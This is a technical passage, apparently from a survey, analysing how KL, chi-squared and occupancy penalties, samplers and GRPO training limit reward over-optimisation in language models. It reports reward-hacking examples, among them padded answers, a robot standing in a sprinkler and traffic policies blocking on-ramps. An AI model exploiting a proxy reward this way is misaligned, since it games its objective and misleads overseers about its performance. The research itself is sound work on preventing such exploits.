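In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each situation. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues also uses this measure. The usual KL penalty compares the policies' choices in each situation, and small differences in those choices can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's choices, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices alone can give a lower bound on the true reward like the one above. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but they differ in conversations with several turns and in tasks that use tools.

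The occupancy measure can't be calculated directly, so they train a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's and use its output to estimate the density ratio. They tested the penalties in five environments:

- Traffic: the proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes, and an unpenalised policy blocks motorway on-ramps.
- Pandemic: the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
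- Glucose: the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- Chatbot: a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one.
- Tomatoes: a robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

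| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

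In the glucose task, penalising occupancy produced nearly all the improvement, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. In the tomato task, replacing KL with chi-squared helped more than penalising occupancy. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the spread between training runs. Penalising only the situations visited, not the actions taken, gave mixed results. In traffic, the chi-squared version (−2.18) barely beat the base policy, while in the pandemic task the KL version (−10.24) did best. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of weights, so they depend less on careful tuning.

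### What the penalties assume and cost

Like a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty protects only against exploits that are rare under the reference. In the example where the reference pads 20% of its answers, padding at β = 1 rises to 36% under the chi-squared penalty and 40.5% under KL. At β = 0.2, the concise answer falls to the cut-off, so the chi-squared policy always pads, while the KL policy still gives the concise answer about 3% of the time.

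The chi-squared penalty also suppresses rare outputs that are good. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers is correct, and the proxy scores correct answers 1 and all others 0. With a KL penalty at β = 0.082, 95% of the optimised model's answers are correct. With chi-squared at the same β, only 0.13% are, and reaching 95% requires a β of about 0.0001. Lowering β that far is safe only with a very accurate proxy. Coverage C is 10,000 here, so the regret bound of 2ε√C is below 1 only if ε is under 0.005. On hard problems that the reference model rarely solves, developers must either give up most of the possible improvement or optimise beyond what the guarantee covers.

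Later work has done more to extend the method than to test whether it protects against over-optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) derives a version of its training method with the same combined penalty. According to *ARMOR*, research on training with automatically checked answers has used alternatives to KL mainly to keep answers varied or encourage exploration, not to prevent over-optimisation. The experiments on χPO and on inference-time pessimism come from overlapping teams, so neither independently replicates the other. The chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues is a separate test, but it found only a small advantage over KL.

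A stronger penalty may not be the best remedy either. *iADD* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but did not match the paper's own method, which uses no KL penalty. The comparison didn't include chi-squared, but any penalty on distance from the reference model can limit performance in the same way.

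## What do Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities guarantee about the distribution reached?

A penalty on departure from the reference defines a target policy, such as the Gibbs distribution π_β for the KL penalty, but an algorithm still has to reach it. One way is to run a random process whose distribution gradually approaches π_β. Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities are properties of the target distribution that limit how long this takes. They guarantee only that the process approaches its target, so they can hold even when the target puts most of its probability on exploits.

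### Langevin dynamics

Suppose for now that each output is a point x in a continuous space, such as the pixel values of an image. Define the score

s(x) = r̂(x) + β·ln π_ref(x),

so that π_β is proportional to exp(s/β). Langevin dynamics repeatedly takes a small step uphill on this score and adds random noise:

x_new = x + η·∇s(x) + √(2ηβ)·z.

Here η is the step size, the gradient ∇s(x) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and z is standard normal noise drawn anew at each step. Without noise, the process would climb to a nearby peak and stop. A higher temperature adds more noise, so the process wanders further from the peaks.

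The Gibbs distribution is where the climbing and the noise balance. Let p be the probability density of the process at some moment. As the steps become very small, the net flow of probability through each point is

p·∇s − β·∇p.

The first term is the uphill push, and the second is noise spreading probability from crowded regions to sparse ones. They cancel everywhere when ∇ln p = ∇s/β, so p is proportional to exp(s/β). Under mild conditions, the process approaches this distribution from any starting point, but we can't tell from this alone how long it takes.

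### The two inequalities

A distribution π satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant κ > 0 if, for every smooth function g,

Var_π(g) ≤ (1/κ)·E_π[|∇g|²].

Under a Poincaré inequality, a quantity that varies a lot across the distribution must change steeply in places that have substantial probability. If a distribution has two clusters with almost no probability between them, κ is very small. A function that is 0 on one cluster and 1 on the other has variance 1/4 if the clusters are equally likely, but it changes only in the gap, so its average squared slope can be close to zero.

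The log-Sobolev inequality compares two distributions. It holds with constant α > 0 if, for every distribution p with a smooth density,

KL(p‖π) ≤ (1/(2α))·E_p[|∇ln(p/π)|²].

The expectation on the right, the relative Fisher information, measures how steeply the density ratio p/π changes from point to point. If p is far from π overall, the ratio must change noticeably between neighbouring points, and Langevin dynamics acts to smooth out such differences. (Some papers define the constants as 1/κ and 1/α, so that a large constant means slow convergence.)

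Each inequality gives a rate of convergence in a few lines. Let p_t be the distribution of the process at time t, and let h = p_t/π_β be its density ratio to the target. The flow of probability above simplifies to −β·π_β·∇h. The chi-squared divergence of p_t from π_β is the variance of h under π_β, and integration by parts shows that it changes at the rate

dχ²/dt = −2β·E_β[|∇h|²] ≤ −2βκ·χ²,

where the last step is the Poincaré inequality with g = h. The same calculation for KL, using the log-Sobolev inequality, gives

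dKL/dt = −β·E_p[|∇ln h|²] ≤ −2βα·KL.

Both divergences therefore shrink at least exponentially:

- Poincaré: χ²(p_t‖π_β) ≤ exp(−2βκt)·χ²(p_0‖π_β)
- log-Sobolev: KL(p_t‖π_β) ≤ exp(−2βαt)·KL(p_0‖π_β)

These are distances from the target π_β. The KL penalty in the training objective measures distance from the reference instead, and that distance usually grows as the process approaches π_β.

A log-Sobolev inequality implies a Poincaré inequality with the same constant, but the reverse is false. The log-Sobolev inequality requires the target to have tails about as thin as a normal distribution's. The density proportional to exp(−|x|) has thicker tails, so it satisfies only the Poincaré inequality.

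The difference between the two inequalities matters most when the process starts far from its target. The chi-squared divergence can be exponential in the KL divergence or larger, so the waiting time from the Poincaré bound grows in proportion to the starting KL divergence, while the waiting time from the log-Sobolev bound grows only with its logarithm. In *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, Vempala and Wibisono (2019) estimate that for a reasonable start in n dimensions, relying on Poincaré alone adds a factor of n to the waiting time.

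### A normal distribution worked through

Suppose each output is a single number, the reference is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy reward is r̂(x) = 3x. At β = 1 the Gibbs distribution is normal with mean 3 and variance 1. A normal distribution with variance v has κ = α = 1/v, so both constants are 1. If the process starts from the reference, its mean at time t is 3·(1 − e^(−t)) and its variance stays at 1.

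| Time t | Mean | KL from π_β (nats) | Log-Sobolev bound | χ² from π_β | Poincaré bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8,102 | 8,102 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 2.4 | 1,097 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.18 | 148 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 20 |

The log-Sobolev bound is exact in this example. The Poincaré bound is far too high because the chi-squared divergence starts out enormous and at first falls much faster than the bound's rate of e^(−2t). It slows to that rate only near the end.

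Halving the temperature moves the target's mean to 6, which raises the starting KL divergence to 18 nats. The constants stay at 1, but the exponent 2βα falls from 2 to 1. Reaching a KL divergence of 0.01 nats then takes 7.5 units of time instead of 3.1.

### Steps of finite size

A computer has to take steps of finite size, which changes the long-run distribution. Vempala and Wibisono calculate this change exactly for a normal target distribution. At β = 1, with a target variance of 1 and step size η, the process settles at a variance of 1/(1 − η/2).

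| Step size η | Long-run variance | KL from the target (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.15 |

At a step size of 2 or more, the process never converges. The errors add up across dimensions, so with 1,000 independent coordinates, a step size of 0.1 leaves a KL divergence of 0.67 nats no matter how long the process runs.

For other targets, they prove a bound that needs only two assumptions: a log-Sobolev inequality, and a limit L on how quickly the gradient of ln π_β changes from place to place. If each step moves by η times that gradient, and η is at most α/(4L²), then after k steps

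KL ≤ exp(−αηk)·KL(start) + 8ηnL²/α.

The first term shrinks as the process runs, but the second, the error from finite steps, shrinks only with a smaller η. The target can have several peaks as long as it satisfies the inequality.

The bound can greatly overestimate the number of steps needed. In the example with a target mean of 3, it guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 nats after about 10,900 steps of size 0.000625, but the exact formulas show that 30 steps of size 0.1 are enough. A more serious limitation is that the number of steps depends on α, which is rarely known for a learned reward and may be extremely small.

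### How barriers slow sampling at low temperatures

The constants κ and α can collapse as the temperature falls. Suppose the score has two peaks separated by a valley. To move from the lower peak to the higher one, the process first has to go downhill, against its own drift, with only noise to carry it. Let B be the height of the lower peak above the highest pass between them. Menz and Schlichting (2012), in *Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape*, give a new proof of the Eyring–Kramers formula, a result from the study of chemical reactions that describes the waiting time. In one dimension, the time scale 1/(βκ) is approximately

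2π/√(c₁·c₂) · exp(B/β),

where c₁ and c₂ are the curvatures of the score at the lower peak and at the pass. With both curvatures equal to 1 and a barrier of height 10, this gives the following.

| β | exp(B/β) | Time scale for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 930 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 138,000 |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 3 billion |

The proof splits the variance of any quantity into its variation around each peak and the squared differences between its averages at different peaks. The variation around each peak disappears quickly, because the process soon spreads out around whichever peak it is near, but the differences between peaks disappear only through rare jumps, and waiting for those jumps takes up nearly all of the time. Someone monitoring the process could therefore see its averages settle long before it had reached the other peak.

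The log-Sobolev constant α can be smaller than the Poincaré constant κ. If one peak is higher than the other by G, the bound on 1/α is about G/(2β) times 1/κ at low temperatures. That factor is 10 when G = 2 and β = 0.1, which is small compared with the exponential factor in 1/κ.

With a non-uniform reference, the exponent B/β is the fall in proxy reward divided by β, plus the fall in ln π_ref. Raising the temperature β shrinks only the first term. If outputs at the pass are a million times less likely under the reference than those at the lower peak, crossing takes about a million times as long, even if the proxy reward is constant throughout.

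### The Holley–Stroock bound

Finding every barrier in a learned reward is impractical, but there is a bound that needs only the range of its scores. If the reference has Poincaré constant κ_ref and the proxy scores span a range R, then the constant of π_β is at least

κ_β ≥ exp(−R/β)·κ_ref.

The proof changes from π_β to π_ref on the left-hand side of the Poincaré inequality and back on the right-hand side. Together, the two changes introduce a factor of at most exp(R/β), which is the largest value of the density ratio π_β/π_ref divided by the smallest.

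This factor also capped the density ratio of a Gibbs distribution earlier. When R/β is 2, Langevin dynamics converges at least 14% as fast as it would if the reference were the target and the noise were the same. When R/β is 10, the guaranteed rate is only 1/22,026 of the rate for the reference.

The bound holds for any arrangement of scores within the range, so it can be very loose. In the normal example, the reward 3x is unbounded, so the bound gives no guarantee. The Poincaré constant of π_β is still 1 at every temperature, because a steady slope creates no barrier, however large the range of scores.

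### When low temperatures are harmless

If there are no barriers, convergence can remain fast as the temperature β falls. Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Measures*, compare landscapes by how convergence time depends on temperature. Their results assume the score stays fixed as β falls, which is exactly true only when the reference distribution is uniform.

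| Shape of the score | Poincaré constant κ as β falls | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| A single peak, curved downwards at least a fixed amount everywhere | Grows like 1/β | Roughly constant |
| A connected set of equally high maxima | Stays above a fixed positive number | Grows like 1/β |
| Separate peaks | Shrinks exponentially in 1/β | Grows exponentially in 1/β |

The paper's own theorem covers the middle row. It applies when the maxima form a smooth, connected surface without edges, the score falls off sharply enough on either side of it, and every other flat point is a local minimum of the score. An example in two dimensions is s(x) = |x|²/2 − |x|³/3, which is highest on the circle of radius 1 and has a local minimum at the centre. At low temperature, the process quickly reaches the circular ridge and then wanders around it. The time needed to explore the ridge depends on its shape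 through the first non-trivial eigenvalue of its Laplacian, which is 1 for this circle. At β = 0.01, this takes time of order 100, whereas crossing a barrier of height 1 would take time of order exp(100).

This case matters for neural networks with more parameters than they need to fit their data, because many settings of the weights can fit equally well, and those settings often seem to be connected. Here x stands for the network's weights instead of an output, so the Gibbs distribution is over networks.

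Chewi and Stromme (2024), in *The ballistic limit of the log-Sobolev constant equals the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant*, find the exact low-temperature limit when there is a single best point x*. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition from optimisation theory, which requires

s(x*) − s(x) ≤ (C/2)·|∇s(x)|²

at every x. The condition means that the score can be flat only at its maximum, so climbing without noise always succeeds. It also makes the remaining shortfall shrink at least as fast as exp(−2t/C). Under this condition and a mild limit on curvature, they prove that as β falls to zero

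- β·α tends to 1/C, for the smallest C that satisfies the condition;
- β·κ tends to the smallest curvature of the score at x*.

The log-Sobolev rate of Langevin dynamics therefore approaches the rate of noiseless climbing, and neither constant causes an exponential slowdown.

The two limits can differ a great deal. For example, s(x) = −x² − 3·sin²x has its only peak at x = 0 but nearly levels off around x = 2.2. The curvature at the peak is 8, while 1/C is about 0.18, so at low temperature the Poincaré inequality gives a convergence rate about 45 times the log-Sobolev rate. The Poincaré rate describes the final approach, once the process is near the peak. The log-Sobolev rate also accounts for how slowly a process that starts further out crosses the nearly level stretch.

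These limits require a single best point. If a whole region shares the highest score, π_β tends to a uniform distribution over that region, and the process still needs time to explore it, so the constants can't grow like 1/β.

### Sampling as a way to optimise

At low temperature, a sample from the Gibbs distribution is likely to have nearly the highest score, so researchers have also used these inequalities to analyse optimisation. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, study the training of a model with d weights, where the score is minus the average loss on the training data. Their algorithm adds noise to gradients estimated from part of the data. They divide its expected excess loss on new data into three parts:

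- The algorithm's distribution differs from the Gibbs distribution. This part shrinks with more and smaller steps, if the gradient estimates are accurate enough.
- The Gibbs distribution fits the training data better than new data. This part shrinks as the dataset grows.
- The Gibbs distribution doesn't put all its probability on the best weights. This part is of order β·d·ln(1 + 1/β), so it shrinks as the temperature falls.

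Lowering the temperature therefore improves the target distribution but makes it harder to reach. In their bound, the number of steps grows as a power of d, 1/β and 1/κ, so it grows exponentially with 1/β when 1/κ does.

In high dimensions, the temperature β must be very low to bring the loss close to its minimum. According to *Langevin Dynamics* (Chen, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2024), getting within a tolerance τ of the minimum in d dimensions requires β of order τ/d, even for the simple loss |x|². The average of that loss under the Gibbs distribution is dβ/2, so with 1,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, β must be about 0.0002. At twice that temperature, a perfect sampler would come within the tolerance less than once in 10⁴¹ draws.

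Chen and colleagues also show that optimisation requires less than sampling, because the process only has to visit a near-best point once. They prove that a Poincaré inequality bounds the time until such a visit, without showing that the process has reached the Gibbs distribution. For smooth losses that grow quickly enough far from the origin, the visit takes at most of order max{d³/κ³, d²/(κ²τ²)} gradient calculations, ignoring logarithms and assuming κ ≤ 1.

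They also point out a simpler way to get from sampling to optimisation. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the Gibbs distribution gives near-best points a probability of at least 0.5, and the process is within 0.1 of it in total variation, then the process is at a near-best point with probability at least 0.4. Approximate convergence is therefore enough for optimisation, but a process that is off by 0.1 could, 10% of the time, produce an output that the Gibbs distribution almost never produces.

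### The spectral gap for text

Text has no gradient, because nothing lies between one word and the next. The counterpart of Langevin dynamics is a Markov chain, which moves at random from one output to another with probabilities that depend only on the current output. Suppose that x is drawn from the target π and x′ is the chain's next output. If the chain is reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x, its Poincaré inequality is

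Var_π(g) ≤ (1/γ)·½·E[(g(x) − g(x′))²].

For a Markov chain, the inequality uses the average squared change in one move instead of the average squared slope. The spectral gap is the largest γ for which the inequality holds for every g. If the chain has no negative eigenvalues, meaning it has no tendency to alternate between groups of outputs, each step multiplies the chi-squared divergence from the target by at most (1 − γ)².

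The simplest chain for a Gibbs distribution uses the Metropolis–Hastings method with proposals from the reference:

1. Start with any answer x.
2. Draw a new answer y from the reference model.
3. Move to y with probability min(1, exp((r̂(y) − r̂(x))/β)). Otherwise stay at x.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The spectral gap of this chain is exactly 1/w, where w is the largest density ratio π_β(y)/π_ref(y) over all answers y. *Explicit convergence bounds for Metropolis Markov chains* (2022) attributes this result to Gåsemyr (2006), and *Convergence Rate of Multiple-try Metropolis Independent sampler* (2021) credits Liu (1996) with the underlying calculation for finite sets of outputs.

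One half of the proof shows that the gap is at least 1/w. The acceptance probability equals min(1, w(y)/w(x)), where w(x) is the density ratio at x. This is never less than w(y)/w, so the chain moves from x to y with probability at least

π_ref(y)·w(y)/w = π_β(y)/w.

Each step therefore behaves like a fresh draw from the target with probability 1/w, wherever the chain is. To bound the gap from above, let x* be the answer with the largest density ratio. From x*, the chain moves to each other answer y with probability exactly π_β(y)/w. If g is 1 at x* and 0 elsewhere, half its average squared change per step is exactly 1/w times its variance, so the gap is at most 1/w.

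Wang (2020), in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, shows that the total variation distance after k steps is at most (1 − 1/w)^k and that no faster exponential rate is possible from the worst starting point. He also proves that, under certain conditions, every starting point has the same rate, so starting from a good answer doesn't improve it. In the earlier three-outcome example, treating each kind of answer as one output gives the following.

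| β | Largest density ratio w | Spectral gap 1/w | Steps that guarantee a total variation distance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0 | 0.14 | 31 |
| 2.3 | 67 | 0.015 | 309 |
| 1 | 5,735 | 0.00017 | 26,400 |
| 0.5 | 9,999 | 0.0001 | 46,000 |

At low temperatures, nearly all of the time is spent waiting for the reference to propose an exploit, which it does once in 10,000 draws. The gap stops shrinking near 0.0001 because an output's density ratio cannot exceed one divided by its reference probability. The reference probability of an individual long text is so small that this limit helps little, and w can then be close to its other limit, exp(R/β).

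If the density ratio has no upper limit, there is no spectral gap. Suppose the reference's probability of writing an x-page answer falls like e^(−2x), while the reward model adds β points per page. The Gibbs distribution's tail then falls like e^(−x), so the density ratio grows like e^x. *Poincaré inequalities for Markov chains* (2022) analyses a chain of this kind. With these numbers, the error after k steps falls only in proportion to 1/k, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many steps.

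### Small edits instead of fresh draws

A chain can also propose small changes to the current answer. Kim and Rao (2026) study proposals that would reproduce the reference distribution if the chain accepted all of them, in *Spectral Gap Inheritance for Metropolis–Hastings with Reversible Proposals*. They show that the resulting chain's spectral gap is between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β) times the gap of the proposals alone, which is the Holley–Stroock bound for Markov chains. When R/β is 2, the chain's gap is at least about 14% of the proposals' gap. An earlier lower bound by Vollmer (2015) used the fourth power of exp(−R/β), which would guarantee only 0.03%. Kim and Rao also prove that the chain can still have a positive gap when scores have an upper limit but no lower one, under extra conditions on how the proposals move between high-scoring and low-scoring regions.

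Small edits can be far more efficient than fresh draws. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens that are independent under both the reference and the target, and the largest density ratio for each token is 2. The largest ratio for the whole answer is then 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, so fresh draws give a spectral gap of about 10⁻¹⁵. A chain that picks one token at random and proposes a replacement from the reference has a gap of 1/100.

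Real tokens depend on one another, so barriers return. Suppose the target splits its probability about equally between English and French answers, and the chain changes one word at a time. To switch languages, it has to pass through mixed drafts. If these drafts have a total probability of one in a million, the spectral gap is at most about four in a million, so the chain needs on the order of 250,000 steps or more to balance the two languages. A chain that proposes whole new answers has no such barrier, but its gap is limited by the largest density ratio.

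## Do the training and sampling methods in use reach the Gibbs distribution?

Most developers train a policy with gradient steps, or draw a few answers and choose among them, rather than running chains like these. Choosing among draws comes close to the Gibbs distribution at mild temperatures, but the number of draws needed grows exponentially as the temperature falls. Reinforcement learning may stop far from its optimum, and some common training objectives have an optimum other than the Gibbs distribution.

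### Mode collapse

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, which is called mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the exact optimum is often collapsed too, so better training wouldn't fix the problem. This optimum is the Gibbs distribution, which multiplies the reference odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an answer that scores 0.1 points higher than another becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely if the two were equally likely under the reference model. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually have equal scores and so keep their reference odds, which means a rare solution stays as rare relative to a common one as it was under the reference model.

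When the rarer of two answers scores higher, the Gibbs distribution makes them equally likely at a single value of β. In one simulation, the answers scored 0.75 and 1 and had reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so that value is β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13. The trained policy changed its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, which suggests that training can get close to the optimum in very small problems.

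GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes all answers that score at least some threshold and finds the one, z, that the reference makes likeliest. It then replaces the reward of each answer y above the threshold with

r̂(z) + β·[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

In the Gibbs formula, the last term cancels π_ref(y), so every answer above the threshold gets the same probability.

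The first test of MARA rewarded the language model Qwen2.5-3B for writing either 1 or 2 in the correct format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model preferred. The exact optimum keeps the base model's odds between the two, so a run that ended up writing only 2 did not reach it. Many of the MARA runs wrote both numbers about equally often.

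A second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts. A separate reward model, not used in training, also scored the answers.

| Training | Training reward | Separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

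MARA's higher scores from the separate model are only mild evidence of less over-optimisation, because the standard errors in that column are about 0.1. But MARA removes the reference's protection above the threshold. If training finds a strange string that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold, the target distribution gives it the same probability as the most natural correct answer.

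### What GRPO optimises

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training on answers that a program can check. It draws a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the usual objective, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the frozen initial model.

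Dividing the rewards by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ, so the effective temperature changes during training. In the earlier example of concise and padded answers, let p be the probability of padding. With large groups, σ = √(p(1 − p)), and training settles where

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln(0.2/0.8) + 1/(βσ).

| β | Padding under the Gibbs distribution | Padding under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 41% |
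| 1 | 40% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 65% | Nearly 100% |

At β = 0.5 the equation has no solution. As padding becomes more common, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens relative to the reward, so padding keeps increasing until the policy almost always pads.

The KL term can introduce another discrepancy, because training estimates it from sampled text. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the estimators. InstructGPT used −ln u, where u = π_ref(y)/π(y), while DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used u − 1 − ln u. Both equal KL(π‖π_ref) on average. But differentiating the second formula while treating the sampled answers as fixed gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have penalised the forward KL by accident.

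The forward KL has a different optimum,

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r̂(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. It penalises a policy for abandoning what the reference normally writes, however rare the new answers are under the reference. Rarity therefore gives little protection against exploits. In the three-outcome example at β = 2.3, exploits make up 0.67% of the Gibbs distribution but 76% of the forward-KL optimum.

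*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a correction that multiplies each sample's estimate by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that generated it. This makes the gradient an unbiased estimate of the intended gradient.

### Keeping or dropping the KL term

Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. Lambert describes it as part of training reasoning models this way, and the paper on small search agents keeps it. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) gives a GRPO objective without it. The DeepSeek report finds that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics.

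Many of the penalties still in use are weak. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a penalty weight of 0.001 for grade-school mathematics problems. At that weight, the penalty for a policy 100 nats from its reference is only 0.1 points, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

In the same paper's other experiments, which rewarded only the final outcome, GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty. The penalty had a weight of 0.04 and measured distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of data, because the models were trained from scratch and had no separate reference policy. It kept training stable but did not hold the policy near a fixed starting point.

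Without a KL penalty, every policy that always earns the maximum reward is optimal, and the training path determines which one results. As β approaches zero, the Gibbs distribution approaches just one of these policies, which is the reference policy restricted to answers that earn the maximum reward.

### How far gradient training gets

Gradient training also takes a different route from the one that the Gibbs distribution follows as its temperature falls. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter and there is no KL penalty, that parameter grows at the rate

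π(y)·(r̂(y) − E[r̂]).

Along the Gibbs path, an answer's log-probability grows at the rate r̂(y) − E[r̂]. Gradient updates include an additional factor of π(y), so gradient training is slow to discover rare answers, including rare exploits.

In the three-outcome example, with exact gradients and each kind of answer treated as one output, good answers reach 99% after about 30 units of training time. At that point exploits make up about 0.003% and the true reward is 0.99, compared with 0.174 at the best KL temperature. Exploits take over only after about 47,000 units, so in this example stopping training well before the optimum protects much better than using a KL penalty.

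Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use this kind of analysis to classify reward errors by their effect on training:

- Harmful: a bad answer scores higher than the best one, which can cause over-optimisation. A middling score can also do harm if the bad answer starts out likelier than the best one, because training may stall on it.
- Benign: the wrong score is below the policy's initial average, so training generally doesn't favour that answer, or the initial policy almost never gives the answer.
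- Beneficial: a mediocre answer that starts out likelier than the best one gets a low score, so training doesn't stall on it.

In their simulation of a beneficial error, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. With the correct rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there. When they wrongly scored that answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They prove that this stall can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

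The claim that errors on rare answers are benign holds only for a limited amount of training. With feature vectors of length 1, each extra unit of training time lowers the highest initial probability the theorem allows for such an answer by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The theory also assumes a simple softmax policy, exact gradients, a single prompt and no KL penalty. In a real network, answers share features, so an exploit that resembles good answers can become more likely along with them.

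To test the classification, Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models against 13 reward models. A measure of accuracy that ignored rankings they expected to be harmless usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In another experiment, a model had to satisfy two constraints, one of which was sometimes much easier at the start. In that case, giving half the reward for each constraint could teach the model to satisfy only the easier one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both.

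A policy can also stay near the reference during training because the proxy reward varies too little across its answers for it to learn quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given gain in reward is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the proxy reward under the initial policy. Making v a thousand times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. The result holds for training with a KL penalty, even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. A small KL divergence at the end of training may therefore mean that learning was slow, rather than that the policy has reached an optimum near the reference.

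GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the scores within a group, which compensates for small differences in score. But a group whose answers all score the same still contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

### How many draws soft best-of-n needs

Sampling at answer time avoids these training problems. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, if scores span a range R, the KL divergence from the Gibbs distribution to soft best-of-n is at most

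sinh²(R/(2β))/n.

For large R/β, this is about exp(R/β)/(4n).

| R/β | Draws that guarantee a KL divergence of 0.01 nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 140 |
| 5 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 550,000 |
| 20 | 12 billion |

The paper's two-outcome example converges faster than 1/n, which contradicts its claim that convergence can't be faster than that in general. When the two answers' scores differ by one point, the better-scoring one has a reference probability of 20% and β = 1, the divergence is 0.040 nats with two draws, 0.012 with four and 0.003 with eight. Each doubling of the draws cuts the divergence by nearly a factor of four, so the table can greatly overstate the number of draws needed.

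Soft best-of-n still needs many draws to match the Gibbs distribution at a low temperature, because it can't make any output more than n times as likely as under the reference. At β = 1 in the three-outcome example, the Gibbs distribution makes exploits 5,735 times as likely as under the reference, so matching it would take at least that many draws.

| Draws n | Exploits chosen | Average true reward |
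|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | −0.03 |
| 10,000 | 41% | −1.8 |
| 100,000 | 56% | −2.6 |
| Gibbs distribution | 57% | −2.7 |

With 100 draws, the method is far from its target and earns more true reward than the Gibbs distribution does at any temperature.

Longer answers need more samples when every token adds to the score. Suppose an answer has 50 independent tokens, each with the two options just described. To guarantee a total divergence of at most 0.01 nats, the bound requires sampling about 11 million whole answers. Choosing each token separately takes about 1,300 draws per token, or 65,000 in total, but the reward model must then score individual tokens.

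### Markov chains for language models

Several recent samplers for text use Markov chains. *Sample, Don't Search* builds a Metropolis–Hastings chain whose long-run distribution is π_β. The theorem it cites guarantees convergence from any starting answer but doesn't bound the number of steps this takes. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) also uses the Metropolis–Hastings accept-or-reject step, to correct samples from a distribution that is easier to sample from.

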